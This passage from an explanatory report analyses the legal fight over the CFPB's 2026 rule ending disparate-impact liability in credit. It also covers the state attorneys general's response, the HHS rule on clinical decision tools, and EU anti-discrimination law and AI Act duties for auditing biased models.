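The bureau's main argument is based on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws whose text refers to consequences. The employment law, for instance, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing law covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit law contains no such phrase.

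Opponents reply that the housing law has a second provision, on property transactions such as mortgages, that also lacks such a phrase. The Supreme Court still read that provision in 2015 as covering disparate impact. The bureau answers that the provision sits next to an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would serve no purpose if the law banned only intentional discrimination. It argues that the credit law's exemptions are different because they protect lenders who openly consider a characteristic such as age. The distinction is serious, though the court explained the housing provision only briefly.

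The legislative history favours the opponents. When Congress extended the law to race in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Federal Reserve's regulations relied on such statements for decades. The bureau gives them little weight because Congress votes on a law's text, not on committee reports. Opponents also note that the law requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages. They think this implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that the provision may only distinguish degrees of intent.

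Lower courts have mostly sided with the opponents, though with little analysis. The clearest precedent is a 1982 case in which American Express cancelled a widow's card under a policy of ending supplementary accounts when the main cardholder died. The appeals court ruled that she did not have to prove intent to discriminate. Two other appeals courts have assumed, without deciding, that disparate-impact claims are possible.

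The bureau also makes a constitutional argument. Lenders that fear liability for unequal effects must examine those effects by race and may then adjust their policies to balance the results, which the bureau thinks could amount to treating people differently by race. Opponents object that the bureau gave no examples of lenders doing this. They add that one applicant's loan does not usually prevent another's, so helping some applicants need not hurt others. The second point is weaker for a lender with a fixed amount to lend. The dispute also affects the search for a less discriminatory alternative, because the developer uses race to choose between models, even though the chosen model does not use it to judge applicants.

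Both sides cite AI. Opponents argue that automated models make disparate-impact claims more important because intent is hard to prove. The bureau suggests that such claims burden AI developers and could discourage models that would expand access to credit, but it gives no figures. It adds that if the law leaves unintended effects unpunished, that was Congress's choice. Whatever the statute means, the opponents' practical point seems right for learned proxies, because a test of intent requires a deliberate decision and nobody decided to use the proxy.

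### Two lawsuits

The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force while two lawsuits proceed. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, on 27 May, with the community-lending coalition Rise Economy and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026) argues that lenders may now use models that needlessly exclude creditworthy people, with no duty to adopt fairer ones. The plaintiffs also object to the procedure. The bureau allowed 30 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and made no substantive changes after receiving about 64,500, most of them opposed. The bureau replies that the number and depth of the comments show people had enough time.

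The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. Under the court's schedule, they had to file their main arguments by 29 September and the bureau had to respond by 10 November. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority "may well rule" for the bureau's reading.

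The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. As Rouzer explains, it challenges the same three changes as the first: the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two trial courts in different regions could reach different conclusions.

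Even if the rule survives, a judge in a borrower's lawsuit could disagree with the bureau, because courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies since 2024. If the rule is overturned, borrowers may still be unable to recover for decisions made while it was in force, because the law protects lenders who follow a bureau rule in good faith.

Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the federal housing law. The gap in legal protection is widest for car loans, credit cards, and most personal and student loans, where lenders are generally not allowed to record an applicant's race.

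### The states' response

State law can fill some of the gap. On 12 December 2025, 21 attorneys general urged the bureau to drop its proposal (Orrick, 2025). After the bureau went ahead, 14 state attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois, published joint guidance on 17 September 2026. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, asserts that practices with an unjustified disparate impact remain illegal and that federal agencies cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress. The guidance covers lending, housing, employment, education and health care, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

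The guidance creates no new duties, so its effect depends on each state's existing laws and on whether officials bring cases. The Earnest settlement illustrates two possible grounds for such cases. Massachusetts alleged that using college default rates violated the federal credit law and therefore the state's consumer protection law. Separately, it alleged that the practice was unfair and discriminatory under the state law itself. The bureau's rule undermines the first claim but does not directly affect the second.

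Illinois and New Jersey have acted to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, the lenders' trade association. California's legislature passed a bill to increase fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). A national lender may therefore have to keep testing the models it uses for customers in these states, and using a different model for everyone else would be awkward. A lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to test.

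### Health care: a duty triggered by inputs

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule under the Affordable Care Act specifically for tools that support clinical decisions (45 CFR 92.210). It bars hospitals, insurers and other organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools, which range from paper flowcharts to AI models. The rule does not apply to software developers as such.

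Since 1 May 2025, an organisation must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" one of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and on what the developer has told it.

The first duty depends on what a model's inputs measure, so it can miss a model that isn't given the sensitive attribute. An X-ray network that receives only pixels has no input that measures race, even if its features reveal race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the hospital, but the specific duty to look for a problem would not clearly apply. The algorithm that predicted patients' costs would probably have triggered that duty because it used age and sex, which is unrelated to its racial bias.

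For race, the Affordable Care Act's general ban on discrimination borrows from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 2001 the Supreme Court treated Title VI's own ban as covering only intentional discrimination, so a hospital could argue that an unintended racial effect does not break the law, much as lenders can now argue under the credit rule.

### Europe: unintended effects and data to find them

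European law does not leave the same gap for learned proxies. Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group or one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, whatever the intent, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, and under two metres elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason for the policy, and otherwise indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. A lender could try to justify a model by its accuracy, which would raise the same question about alternatives as the Upstart dispute. The directives do not cover age discrimination in lending.

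Enforcement against algorithms has been rare. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal found that the credit company Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against a man by rejecting his application based on statistics about sex, native language, age and place of residence, without examining his own finances. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company had used most of these characteristics openly, so the case did not test how the law treats a proxy that a model learns.

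The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes many of the systems in the earlier sections as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, prioritise emergency patients, help judges interpret facts and law, or help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending. It also bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to correct them, but the Act does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

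These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. For AI in medical devices, such as software that reads X-rays, the date is August 2028.

The Act also loosens EU privacy law's restrictions on data about ethnic origin and health, which hinder many audits. Article 10(5) lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also limit access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Data on sex and age is not in the restricted category, so developers can already test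 for sex and age bias under ordinary privacy rules.

Because the provision covers correction as well as detection, it could allow methods that need people's ethnicity during training, such as the fixed-weight scores that insurance mathematicians propose. But it only permits developers to use the data, so a bank that has never asked its customers about their ethnicity would still have to ask them or estimate it.
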